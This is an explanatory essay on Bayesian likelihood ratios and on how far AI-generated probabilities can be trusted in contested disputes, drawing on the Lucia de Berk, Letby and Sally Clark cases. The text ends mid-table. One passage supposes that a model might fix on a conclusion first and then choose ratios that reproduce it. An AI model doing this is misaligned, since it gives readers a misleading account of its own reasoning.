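# Can explicit probabilistic reasoning by AI be trusted on contested factual disputes?

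## How evidence is turned into a probability

Explicit probabilistic reasoning means answering a factual question with a probability and showing the starting probability of each possible answer and how much each piece of evidence changed it. The mathematics goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, published in 1763. Legal scholars have argued since about 1970 over whether courts should use it. Anyone can now ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this reasoning in about a minute, but it is unclear how far the answer can be trusted.

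The hard cases are contested factual disputes, in which informed people disagree about a question that has a true answer but no decisive test available. Examples are who committed a burglary when no one confessed and no camera was running, and how the COVID-19 epidemic began. Whether burglars deserve prison doesn't qualify, because the answer depends on values, nor does the boiling point of ethanol, because anyone who doubts it can measure it.

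The probability that a suspect committed a crime can lie between 0 and 1, even though the suspect either did it or didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the standard explanation, which is that the number is a degree of belief supported by the available evidence, not a property of the event. A coin under a cup already shows heads or tails, but 50% is still the right figure for someone who hasn't looked. Critics object that degrees of belief are arbitrary. *Legal Probabilism* replies that they should reflect a conscientious assessment of the evidence, using recorded frequencies where these exist and experience where they don't. This only partly answers the objection, since two conscientious people can still reach different numbers.

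### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Write $P(H \mid E)$ for the probability of a hypothesis $H$ given the evidence $E$. By definition this is the probability that $H$ and $E$ are both true, divided by the probability of $E$. The probability that both are true is also $P(E \mid H) \times P(H)$: first $H$ has to hold, and then $E$ has to occur given $H$. So

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

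The awkward term is $P(E)$, because working it out means considering every way in which the evidence could have come about. There is a way around this. Write the same equation for a rival hypothesis $H'$ and divide one by the other. $P(E)$ appears in both, so it cancels:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H' \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(H')}$$

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds. The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to the other before counting the listed evidence, even if that evidence was already known when the prior odds were set. The posterior odds are the same comparison after counting it.

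The likelihood ratio carries the weight of the evidence. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, explain how to read it. With a ratio of 10,000, the first hypothesis makes the findings 10,000 times as probable as the second does. A ratio of 1 means the findings make no difference, and anything below 1 favours the second hypothesis. They also show why both probabilities are necessary. An expert might report that glass on a suspect's clothes is "consistent with" coming from a broken window. That covers only one account of events, and for all the reader knows, such glass is just as common on the clothes of people who were nowhere near the window. (Note also which way round these probabilities run. Taking the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence is the prosecutor's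 fallacy.)

If exactly one of $H$ and $H'$ is true, odds of $x$ to 1 in favor of $H$ give it a probability of $x/(1+x)$. If both could be false, the odds are still the ratio of their probabilities, but they don't determine the probability of either.

### A worked example

Money has gone missing from an office safe. Five people knew the code, nobody else could have opened it, and everyone agrees that the thief acted alone. The question is whether the bookkeeper took it. With nothing yet to tell the five apart, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. Three pieces of evidence then come in, with invented numbers:

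- The bookkeeper's door card opened the building that night. The probability of this is 60% if she took the money and 10% if she didn't, a likelihood ratio of 6.
- She paid off a debt in cash the following week: 15% if she took the money, 5% if she didn't, a ratio of 3.
- The thief forced open a cash box inside the safe, and her fingerprints aren't on it: 40% if she took the money, 80% if she didn't, a ratio of 1/2.

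Multiplying gives

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 6 \times 3 \times \frac{1}{2} = 2.25$$

The posterior odds are 2.25 to 1, so the posterior probability is 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the items of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once a hypothesis is taken as true, learning one item doesn't change the probability of another.

| | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability | Log-odds (base 2) |
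|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 to 4 | 20% | −2.00 |
| Door card | 6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.58 |
| Cash payment | 3 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 2.17 |
| No fingerprints | 1/2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 1.17 |

The order of the evidence affects the middle rows but not the last one.

The final column shows the logarithm of the odds (log-odds). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each item adds or subtracts a fixed amount: about +2.58 for the door card, +1.58 for the cash payment and −1 for the missing fingerprints. The statistician I. J. Good calls this amount the "weight of evidence", in a passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* *Bayes' rule*, from the online mathematics guide Arbital, points out that evidence with a ratio of 2 to 1 always adds one unit (one bit), wherever the reasoner starts. This is harder to see in percentages, where the same evidence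 moves someone from 50% to 67%, but from 99% only to 99.5%.

### Three ways an AI adviser can reach a number

An AI model asked about the safe could answer "69%" after doing quite different things.

An AI model could give only a final percentage, perhaps with a paragraph of reasons but without intermediate numbers linking the evidence to the answer. Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *ANCHOR* that such percentages are often inaccurate and overconfident, and that they come without an interpretable account of how the model derived them.

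Alternatively, the model could write out the prior odds and the likelihood ratios and multiply them itself. The reader then has the inputs, but the final figure may not follow from them. *BASIL* (2025) checks for this by asking a model separately for the prior probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence, the probability of that evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false, and the posterior. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior from the other numbers, so a mismatch with the model's stated posterior shows an error.

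The model could instead supply the inputs to a program that does the arithmetic. Rootclaim, which publishes probabilistic analyses of public controversies, describes a version of this in *Inside the Calculation*, with people in place of the model. Volunteers propose the hypotheses, the starting probabilities and the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis, and software computes the result. Rootclaim says its team now works full time on teaching AI models to do this kind of inference. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that AI systems in general should do Bayesian updating in the software layer that directs the models and tools, and not necessarily in the models themselves.

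Using a program prevents multiplication errors, but the inputs can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In ANCHOR, a language model lists factors that bear on a question and a program combines them. The simpler of the program's two networks needs the probability of each factor under each hypothesis. The model instead supplies the probability of the hypothesis given the factor, which the program uses as a stand-in. This works if the model's answers assume even starting odds. But suppose its answers to the safe question assumed the 1 to 4 starting odds. It would give 60%, 43% and 11% for the three items considered separately, and the program would treat these as likelihood ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.125. Since this network starts from even odds, the result would be 12% instead of 69%, because the 1 to 4 starting odds would be counted three times instead of once.

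Some evidence suggests that this sort of problem matters in practice. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared programs that combined likelihoods supplied by a model with a model that revised its own stated probability as it searched the web. On 80 forecasting questions, the model's own probabilities scored 70.4 and the best program scored 65.7, even though Murphy had tuned the programs on those same questions. On this scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The likelihoods were rough substitutes, though, based on the model's ratings from 0 to 10 of how typical the search results would look if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. The result is therefore evidence about those inputs more than about Bayes' theorem.

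### Four things "trust" could mean

Suppose the adviser gives a probability of 69%. Someone who trusts that figure might be relying on any of four properties, and a figure can have some of them without the others.

The calculation is the easiest part to check. Prior odds of 1/4 and likelihood ratios of 6, 3 and 1/2 give a probability of 69%, which anyone with a calculator can confirm. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that this is also where AI models have improved most clearly, at least when they can reason at length and run code.

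An adviser is coherent if all the probabilities it states are consistent with each other. If it gives a 69% probability that the bookkeeper is guilty and, in a separate conversation, a 45% probability that she is innocent, it is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. Filbry and colleagues explain the fault with a bet. An agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If it buys a ticket on each outcome at those prices, and the winning ticket pays 1, it spends 1.1 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.1 whichever outcome happens.

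Incoherence of this kind occurs in deployed systems. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities instead of text, on small artificial problems with exactly computable answers. On one problem, Jev returned a probability of 0.84 for an event when asked about it directly and 0.97 when asked to choose between the event and its opposite. The correct value was 0.694 (unrelated to the 69% above). If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, the best choice is to decline at 0.84 but to answer yes at 0.97. Both figures were too high, so if Jev had returned 0.97 both times, its answers would have been coherent but further from the correct value on average.

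An adviser is calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives about 70% turn out true. Calibration is a property of a track record, so a single verdict can't show it. *JevBench* (2026), a set of coherence tests for services like Jev, notes that its own tests need no correct answers, whereas measures of calibration do. In a contested dispute, the correct answer isn't known.

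*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that coherence can't stand in for calibration. A predictor can pass every coherence check while its answers have nothing to do with the truth. A predictor can also be calibrated on each question but incoherent across them. Suppose an event occurs half the time, and a predictor always gives it the right answer, 0 or 1, but always puts the probability of its *not* occurring at 1/2. Each set of answers is calibrated taken separately, yet the two probabilities never sum to 1. In Kato's analysis, incoherence can sometimes prove that calibration is off by at least a certain amount. Finding no such proof means only that calibration hasn't been refuted.

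A verdict is stable if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the inputs, and the 69% is not very stable. If the door card deserves a ratio of 3 instead of 6, the probability drops to 53%. If the cash payment also deserves 2 instead of 3, it drops to 43%, which makes the bookkeeper more likely innocent than guilty. If ten people knew the code instead of five, the original ratios give exactly 50%. By contrast, in a bloodstain example from the primer by Champod and colleagues, the DNA profile is more than a billion times more probable if the suspect left the stain than if an unrelated stranger did. Halving that ratio makes no practical difference to the conclusion about whose blood it is.

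Courts have met this problem with human experts. In Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*, the researcher Lund points out that two people can both apply Bayes' theorem correctly and reach substantially different answers, which leaves a juror wondering whom to believe. An unstable probability isn't necessarily wrong, but it depends in good part on the inputs that a person or model chose.

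All this explains how a verdict can be correctly calculated and coherent and still be badly off. Checking the calculation and the coherence means comparing the adviser's numbers with each other, never with the world. Suppose it emerges that the office staff constantly borrow each other's door cards, so that the probability of the bookkeeper's card opening the building that night was 40% even if she was innocent. The ratio for the card falls from 6 to 1.5 and the posterior from 69% to 36%. Nothing was wrong with the original multiplication, and an adviser that said 69% for guilt and 31% for innocence would have passed the coherence check. Rootclaim's page says that "if the inputs are right, the outputs are indisputable". This is true if the inputs include the list of hypotheses and the links between pieces of evidence, but nearly all the difficulty is in the "if". (And even with perfect inputs,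 69% leaves a 31% chance that someone else took the money.)

### Why write the numbers out

Explicit probabilities are useful even when their inputs are uncertain, mainly because other people can see each step and dispute it. Rootclaim argues that people who draw conclusions from uncertain evidence are implicitly assuming many numbers anyway, and would often reject those numbers if they saw them. This seems largely right. By comparing their steps and not just their final percentages, someone at 69% on the bookkeeper and someone at 36% can quickly discover that they differ only about the door card, then find out how often people borrow it.

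Whether an AI lists its likelihood ratios or gives only its conclusion could soon matter in court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who finds that no American evidence rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. A defence lawyer can do little to challenge a bare conclusion like that, but could at least dispute individual likelihood ratios if the AI had listed them.

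Written-out numbers can also mislead, because a ratio of 6 based on years of door records looks the same as a ratio of 6 based on a guess. Champod and colleagues tell forensic experts to state the basis and limits of every probability. They allow an expert to rely on experience when there are no data, as long as this doesn't give a false impression of scientific accuracy. An AI model's ratios need the same treatment. A model could also settle on 69% first and then pick ratios that produce it. The arithmetic would still be correct, so a reader needs to check where each ratio came from.

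## How the choice of hypotheses changes the answer

Changing either hypothesis can change the weight of the same evidence. In the office theft, the likelihood ratio for the door card fell from 6 to 1.5 once the hypothesis of innocence included the possibility that someone else had borrowed the card.

A house fire leaves an unusual burn pattern on the floor. The pattern has a probability of 0.05 if someone started the fire deliberately and 0.01 if the cause was an electrical accident (these numbers are also invented). It therefore favours arson over an electrical accident by 5 to 1, even though it is rare in arson fires.

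### Broad hypotheses

Not all accidental fires are electrical, though. Suppose that 90% of them are and the other 10% start with cooking, and that a cooking fire leaves this pattern with a probability of 0.6. The probability of the evidence $E$ under a broad hypothesis $A$ is the average over its versions $A_1, A_2, \dots$, weighted by how probable each version is if $A$ is true:

$$P(E \mid A) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid A)\,P(E \mid A_i) = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.069$$

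This is higher than the 0.05 for arson, so the pattern now favours accident by about 1.4 to 1. Starting from even odds, an adviser who thought only of electrical accidents would put arson at 83%, and one who also considered cooking would put it at 42%.

The likelihood of a broad hypothesis therefore depends on the base rates of the specific causes it covers. If about 7% of accidental fires are cooking fires, the pattern favors neither side. Two investigators who put that share at 3% and 15% will disagree about which side the pattern supports, even if they agree completely about what each kind of fire does to a floor.

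The weights also change as evidence comes in. After the burn pattern, cooking makes up 87% of the probability of accident (0.06 out of 0.069), up from 10%. Suppose investigators then learn that the cooker was disconnected, which rules out cooking and is equally probable under the other two explanations. The probability of arson goes back up to 85%. An adviser who kept using the original weights would reduce the probability of accident by only a tenth and put arson at 45%.

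Narrowing a hypothesis to fit the evidence lowers its prior odds. Suppose 5% of arsonists pour a trail of petrol, which leaves the pattern with a probability of 0.9. The pattern is then 13 times as likely under petrol-trail arson as under accident as a whole. But if arson in general and accident start at even odds, the prior odds of petrol-trail arson against accident are only 1 to 20, so its posterior odds are about 0.65 to 1. Combining the likelihood ratio for the narrow hypothesis with the prior odds for the broad one is a mistake, and an easy one to make when each side has many versions, as in the dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

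### Hypotheses that nobody listed

Leaving out cooking as a possible cause doesn't change the 5 to 1 odds favoring arson over an electrical accident, but the 83% is the probability of arson only if the fire had one of those two causes. An adviser can reserve some probability for causes that nobody has thought of. If that share is 10% after counting the evidence, the probability of arson falls from 83% to 75%. Choosing the share is mostly guesswork, since nobody can say how probable a burn pattern is under an unknown cause.

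When people estimate probabilities directly, listing more possibilities can raise the total they assign. In two experiments published by the psychologist David Mandel in 2005, undergraduates judged the probability of terrorism, either as a whole or split into acts by Al Qaeda and acts by people unaffiliated with it. The two parts cover the same acts as the whole, so their probabilities should add up to the same figure. On average they added up to 2.4 times as much. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

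Because of this effect, a list with one entry for arson and five for kinds of accident could produce a higher total for accident than a list with one entry each for arson and accident. The effect doesn't show which total is better, because naming the kinds of accident might remind people of a real possibility they had overlooked, like cooking, or might just inflate every estimate. Asking an AI adviser in separate conversations for the probability of an accident and of each kind of accident would at least show whether its answer depends on the list.

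### Source, activity and offence

Sometimes the hypotheses are fine but concern a different question from the one in dispute. Forensic scientists distinguish hypotheses about the source of a trace (whose blood is this?), the activity that left it (did he break the window?) and the offence (was it burglary?). In the bloodstain example from Champod and colleagues, the DNA ratio of more than a billion is about the source. Suppose the suspect agrees that the blood is his but says he cut his hand while visiting the day before. If the probability of his leaving such a stain is 20% during a break-in and 10% on the visit he describes, the stain favours the break-in by 2 to 1. The DNA ratio doesn't affect this comparison, because the blood is his on either account.

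Suspected murders by hospital staff are especially difficult in this respect. In most murder cases, the police know there was a murder and have to find out who did it. When patients die in hospital, it may be uncertain whether there was any crime at all, as Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, guidance commissioned by a section of the Royal Statistical Society.

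### The case of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague when a baby in her care died suddenly in September 2001. Doctors at first thought the death was natural, but the hospital reclassified it within a day, after managers connected it with de Berk's presence at other recent emergencies. Officials then reviewed earlier deaths and resuscitations during her shifts, and investigators did the same at other hospitals where she had worked.

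Nobody had formally defined an "incident" in the investigation of the nurse Lucia de Berk. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, report that the investigation discarded incidents outside her shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons and relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew what the investigators were looking for. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) reports that several medical experts classified events as inexplicable, and hence suspicious, explicitly because de Berk had been there. One event initially attributed to her stopped counting as an incident after it turned out that she had been on holiday at the time.

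These are the figures that reached the court, with a misprint in an earlier publication corrected by Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong:

| | Juliana | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| Incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who acted as the court's statistician, assumed that every shift on a ward was equally likely to have an incident, whoever was on duty, and that incidents were independent. On these assumptions, the chance of all eight Juliana incidents falling in de Berk's shifts is about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them could have attracted suspicion, and got about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied by the chances of her having at least one incident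 on ward 41 (1 in 73) and at least five on ward 42 (about 1 in 14), which gave 1 in 342 million.

In March 2003 the court sentenced de Berk to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. In 2004 the appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. The appeal judges wrote that statistical calculation had played no part in their verdict. But Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong explain that the judges required convincing proof of only one or two murders, and took the others as proven because it seemed so improbable that one nurse would have so many incidents during her shifts.

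### What was wrong with 1 in 342 million

Part of it was a mathematical error. Each of the three figures is a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if only chance is at work. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), two of whom had been expert witnesses for the defence, show in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* why multiplying p-values doesn't give another p-value. A nurse with ordinary results would have a p-value of about a half on each ward. After 20 wards, the product would be about one in a million, so she would look guilty just for changing jobs often.

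Correcting the multiplication error still leaves the coincidence looking almost impossible. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado write that Fisher's method, a textbook way to combine p-values, would have given 1 in a thousand on Elffers's own data and assumptions. Applying the method to his three figures actually gives about 1 in 1.6 million, which is about 200 times more probable than his result. Most of the remaining problem was in the data and in what Elffers meant by chance.

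Elffers tested the suspicion partly on the data that had produced it. Meester and colleagues compare this to a lottery with a million tickets. John Smith of the Da Costastraat in Leiden had a tiny chance of winning, but when he wins, nobody concludes that the lottery was rigged. One could instead calculate the chance that someone in his street would win, or someone in Leiden, and the data give no reason to prefer one of these calculations. Multiplying by 27 is like choosing the street. Elffers could have considered every nurse in the hospital or in the Netherlands, and would then have calculated a much higher probability of such a coincidence. Green and colleagues give another example. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that a particular day gets eight or more is under 1%, but the chance that some day does is over 93%.

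Meester and colleagues avoided using the same data twice by dropping the Juliana data and using only the Red Cross wards, where de Berk was already a suspect before anyone counted incidents. With her shifts on ward 41 corrected from one to three, the probability of at least six incidents falling in her shifts by chance was 0.022, or about 1 in 45. This approach doesn't address bias in how investigators chose the Red Cross incidents. A Bayesian can keep all the data, because a low prior probability that any given nurse is a murderer makes a separate correction for double use unnecessary, but only if the prior leaves out the cluster that made her a suspect.

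Elffers's version of chance also assumed that innocent nurses are interchangeable. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let the incident rate vary between nurses, following an exponential distribution. An average nurse would have about 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts, and the probability of 14 or more becomes

$$\left(\frac{3.13}{1 + 3.13}\right)^{14} \approx 0.021$$

or about 1 in 49. With identical nurses, the same pooled data give 1 in 3.8 million. They call this a modest amount of variation, which seems generous. It implies that if you pick two nurses at random, one has at least twice the other's rate two-thirds of the time, and they had no measured rates to support this. I would read the 1 in 49 as a demonstration of how much depends on the assumption, more than as the right answer.

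The result was also sensitive to small errors in the data. The table shows no incidents in the 887 Juliana shifts that de Berk didn't work. If people had forgotten or explained away four incidents in those shifts, the 1 in 9 million for that ward becomes about 1 in 30,000, and with eight it becomes 1 in 1,889. The baseline was also misleading. Elffers started from the premise that the ward had had far more incidents than expected, but it had had even more two years earlier. The hospital director hadn't told investigators about those because the ward had a different name then.

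Revising the data can go wrong in the other direction. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) uses figures from the philosopher Ton Derksen and gets a probability of 1 in 688, even with Elffers's multiplication. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong object that it makes no statistical sense to remove, as Derksen did, every incident for which the court didn't hold de Berk responsible.

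### What "innocent" included

Elffers told the court that a tiny probability of coincidence wouldn't prove murder. He offered three other explanations: de Berk might be a bad nurse, she might have had harder shifts, or someone might have set her up. The judges rejected the first two and ignored the third. They also asked de Berk why so many patients had died on her shifts, and she had no explanation.

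Independent experts later found many innocent explanations for the evidence against de Berk. Green and colleagues report a lot of evidence that she was more conscientious than many colleagues. A nurse who checks patients more often notices emergencies sooner, so more of them are recorded during her shifts. The hospital had also started moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward at about the time she qualified for more difficult work. These are specific ways the evidence could have arisen if she was innocent, just as cooking is a specific way a fire can start by accident. Each might be improbable beforehand, but leaving it out can reverse the answer if it makes the evidence much more probable.

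An explicitly Bayesian analysis had the same problem. The econometrician Aart de Vos, whose calculation Meester and colleagues summarise, started with a 1 in 100,000 probability of guilt. He then applied likelihood ratios of 1/2 for the fact that de Berk never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 7,000 for the 14 incidents and 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a compulsion. The result is posterior odds of 8.75 to 1 in favour of guilt, or a probability of about 90%. Meester and colleagues say that 90% is certainly not enough to convict anybody, and that the ratios can hardly be justified.

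De Vos's answer was far more cautious than the conclusion people drew from the figure of 1 in 342 million, but it still gave a probability of about 90% to a series of murders that a court later found hadn't happened. Because the calculation is written out, readers can see which inputs to question. If the ratio for the toxicology should be 1 instead of 50, the probability falls to 15%. If the ratio for the incidents should also be 700 instead of 7,000, it falls to under 2%. De Vos used a guess to allow for ordinary variation between nurses, but the 7,000 also depends on how often an innocent nurse would end up with such a list of incidents when her accusers had compiled it.

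The toxicology evidence was later discredited. Metta de Noo, a doctor and the sister-in-law of the hospital's chief paediatrician, doubted the medical evidence and recruited her brother, Derksen, who wrote a book attacking the court's reasoning. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and in 2010 a court acquitted de Berk of everything. The retrial judges praised the nurses, including her, and said medical errors had shortened patients' lives.

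### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance and the Letby chart

Green and colleagues warn against treating murder and coincidence as the only two possibilities, because any evidence against coincidence would then be evidence for murder. Death rates also rise when a hospital admits sicker patients, cuts staff or changes its transfer rules, or when someone else is negligent. On one neonatal ward in England, a rise in deaths looked suspicious until a statistician worked out when it had begun and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula. The time of day can also mislead. In one hospital, most deaths happened in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so for most full-time nurses, more deaths occurred during their shifts than outside them.

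The guidance recommends that investigators consult a panel of experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital, since managers may prefer to believe that a nurse committed murder than to accept an explanation that blames their own decisions. It also recommends blinding, so that a pathologist decides whether a death is suspicious without knowing who was on duty. Suppose a nurse works a quarter of the shifts and 40 patients die of unclear causes, 10 of them on her shifts. If reviewers' expectations lead them to call 60% of the deaths on her shifts suspicious and 20% of the others, she has 6 of the 12 suspicious deaths. Her rate of suspicious deaths per shift is then three times that of the other shifts, even though the overall rate of unclear deaths is the same.

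Clusters of deaths can still be useful evidence. An unusual number of deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, first worried his colleagues. Investigators found altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal doses of sedatives, and in 2000 a court convicted him of 15 murders. Green and colleagues argue that a cluster should prompt a search for such evidence, and that finding none can count in the suspect's favour.

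The best-known current dispute is over the convictions of Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. Prosecutors showed her jury a chart of 25 suspicious events that marked Letby as on duty at every one. Critics, some of whom cite the de Berk case, object that the chart left out other deaths and collapses, and that her presence may have influenced which events seemed suspicious. Defenders of the convictions reply that the chart showed only that she had the opportunity, and that the case rested on medical and other evidence about the individual babies.

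Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. She maintains her innocence, and judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, according to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is reviewing the convictions. In July 2026 it directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that this is understood to be an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. In November her lawyers asked for an urgent review over a different matter, involving a prosecution expert and alleged disclosure failures (IBTimes UK, *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*, 2026). As reported,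 neither matter is about the chart. The convictions stand, and the argument over the chart is unresolved.

### What an AI adviser should disclose

A user who asks an AI adviser whether a cluster of deaths was murder or coincidence has already chosen two hypotheses, probably without meaning to. The adviser should say that these came from the user, name the other explanations it considered and give the probability it assigned to anything else. For a broad hypothesis like "innocent", it should list the versions it averaged over and their weights. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a ratio of 7,000 accounts for the possibility that a conscientious nurse had sicker patients.

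The adviser should also say whether the hypotheses came before or after the evidence, and who selected the evidence. For a list of 14 incidents, the reader needs to know what counted as an incident, who decided, and whether anyone searched the other shifts equally hard. If the adviser doesn't know, it should say next to its ratio for the cluster that the ratio assumes a fair search.

Blinding might be easier with AI than with people. One instance of a model could list possible causes of a rise in deaths before seeing anything about a suspect, and another could classify each death without seeing the staff rota. This wouldn't help with a cause that no instance lists. After a cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward in Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion, and people discovered only later that new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. Green and colleagues say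 that nobody could have imagined this at the time, which is why some probability has to stay with "something else" however long the list is.

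## Base rates and the prosecutor's fallacy

Prior odds, like de Vos's 1 in 100,000 in the de Berk case, usually come from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a relevant class of cases. People, including trained intelligence analysts, often neglect base rates. In 1987 William Thompson and Edward Schumann named two mistakes of this kind that people make in court, the prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy.

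### One match in a million

Suppose a burglar leaves blood of a type found in 1 person in a million. Ten million people could have committed the burglary, and the police find one whose blood matches.

A prosecutor who tells the jury that there is only a 1 in a million chance that this man is innocent commits the prosecutor's fallacy. One in a million is the probability that an innocent person would match. Of the roughly ten million innocent people, about ten will match, and so will the burglar. If nothing else distinguishes these eleven, the probability that the suspect is the burglar is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

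$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = \frac{1}{10}$$

The prosecutor's figure would be right only if the suspect had been as likely as not to be guilty before anyone tested his blood. (The prosecutor in People v. Collins, a California robbery case, made this mistake with a figure that was itself unsound.)

The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss the match as worthless because about ten innocent people have the same blood. The match raised the probability of guilt from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 11, and other evidence can raise it further. If a witness then identifies the suspect, with a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds of guilt become 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Without the blood match, the same identification would raise the probability to only about 1 in 100,000.

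The size of the pool matters just as much. If only 1,000 people could have reached the building, the match alone makes guilt about 99.9% probable.

### Sally Clark and the 1 in 73 million

Sally Clark was a solicitor in Cheshire, England, whose first son, Christopher, died suddenly in December 1996, aged 11 weeks. The pathologist, Alan Williams, attributed the death to a lung infection. Her second son, Harry, died in January 1998, aged 8 weeks, and Williams found what he took to be injuries from shaking. He then reviewed Christopher's case and decided that this death had also been unnatural, with signs of smothering. In November 1999 a jury convicted Clark of murdering both sons, by 10 votes to 2.

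Most of the trial was about the medical evidence, on which the experts disagreed. The famous statistic came from Roy Meadow, a paediatrician who testified for the prosecution. A large government-funded study had estimated the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the unexplained sudden death of a baby, at 1 in 8,543 for a family like the Clarks, with no smoker, at least one wage and a mother over 26. *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal judgment explaining why she went free, quotes Meadow telling the jury to multiply this figure by itself, which gives about 1 in 73 million. He said that with some 700,000 births a year in Britain, two such deaths in one family would happen by chance about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80 to 1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning each time.

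Squaring the figure is valid only if one SIDS death in a family doesn't change the probability of another. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody had given any evidence for this, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make some families much more prone to SIDS than others. A first death would then be a sign that the family was one of the more prone ones.

Campbell, Hall and colleagues show how large this effect can be in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (2008). In the study that Meadow used, the risk of SIDS was 1 in 214 for families with all three known risk factors (smoking, no earned income, and a mother under 27 with more than one child). Even if deaths are independent among families with the same number of risk factors, the average risk to a later baby in families that have already lost one to SIDS is 1 in 679, about twice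 the general risk of 1 in 1,300.

Meadow's defenders can answer that he had already allowed for this by using the rate for families with none of the three factors. Campbell and colleagues agree that squaring that rate would be correct if those were the only risk factors, but they say nobody can assume so. Their model predicted about 14 second SIDS deaths in a follow-up of 6,373 families who had lost a baby, and there were 18. The difference is within the margin of error, but the result does not rule out risk factors that nobody has identified.

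The size of the error in the 1 in 73 million figure is still disputed. In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, the philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007) points out that many SIDS researchers did believe the deaths were independent, and that bereaved parents take extra care with their next baby. He thinks a first death at most quadruples the risk of a second, which would give 1 in 18 million. A more recent study, described by Medical Xpress (2020), found nearly 4 sudden unexpected deaths per 1,000 births in families with one previous death, more than ten times the national rate of unexplained infant deaths. That comparison overstates the factor for SIDS, because the 4 per 1,000 includes deaths that doctors could explain and some probable murders. A factor of ten would still give only 1 in 7 million.

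Meadow also erred in the once-a-century claim by applying a rate for low-risk families to all 700,000 births, as the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) explains.

### Comparing two rare explanations

Even with the multiplication corrected, the probability of two SIDS deaths in one family is very small. Some newspapers reported the 1 in 73 million figure as the chance that the deaths were accidental, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. Two murders in one family are also rare, and since both babies had died, the probability of each explanation has to be compared with that of the other.

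The mathematician Ray Hill compared the probabilities of SIDS and murder in *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004). According to the science magazine Cosmos, he put the chance of a baby being a homicide victim at 1 in 21,700, which made a single SIDS death about 17 times as probable as a single murder. The ratio is smaller for two deaths because someone who has killed one baby is far more likely than other people to kill another, but Hill estimated that double SIDS was still between 4.5 and 9 times as probable as double murder. If these were the only two explanations, the probability of double SIDS would be between 82% and 90% before considering any medical evidence.

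Sesardic reached the opposite conclusion with different base rates. The table compares his main example with the upper end of Hill's range.

| | Estimate favouring SIDS | Estimate favouring murder |
|---|---|---|
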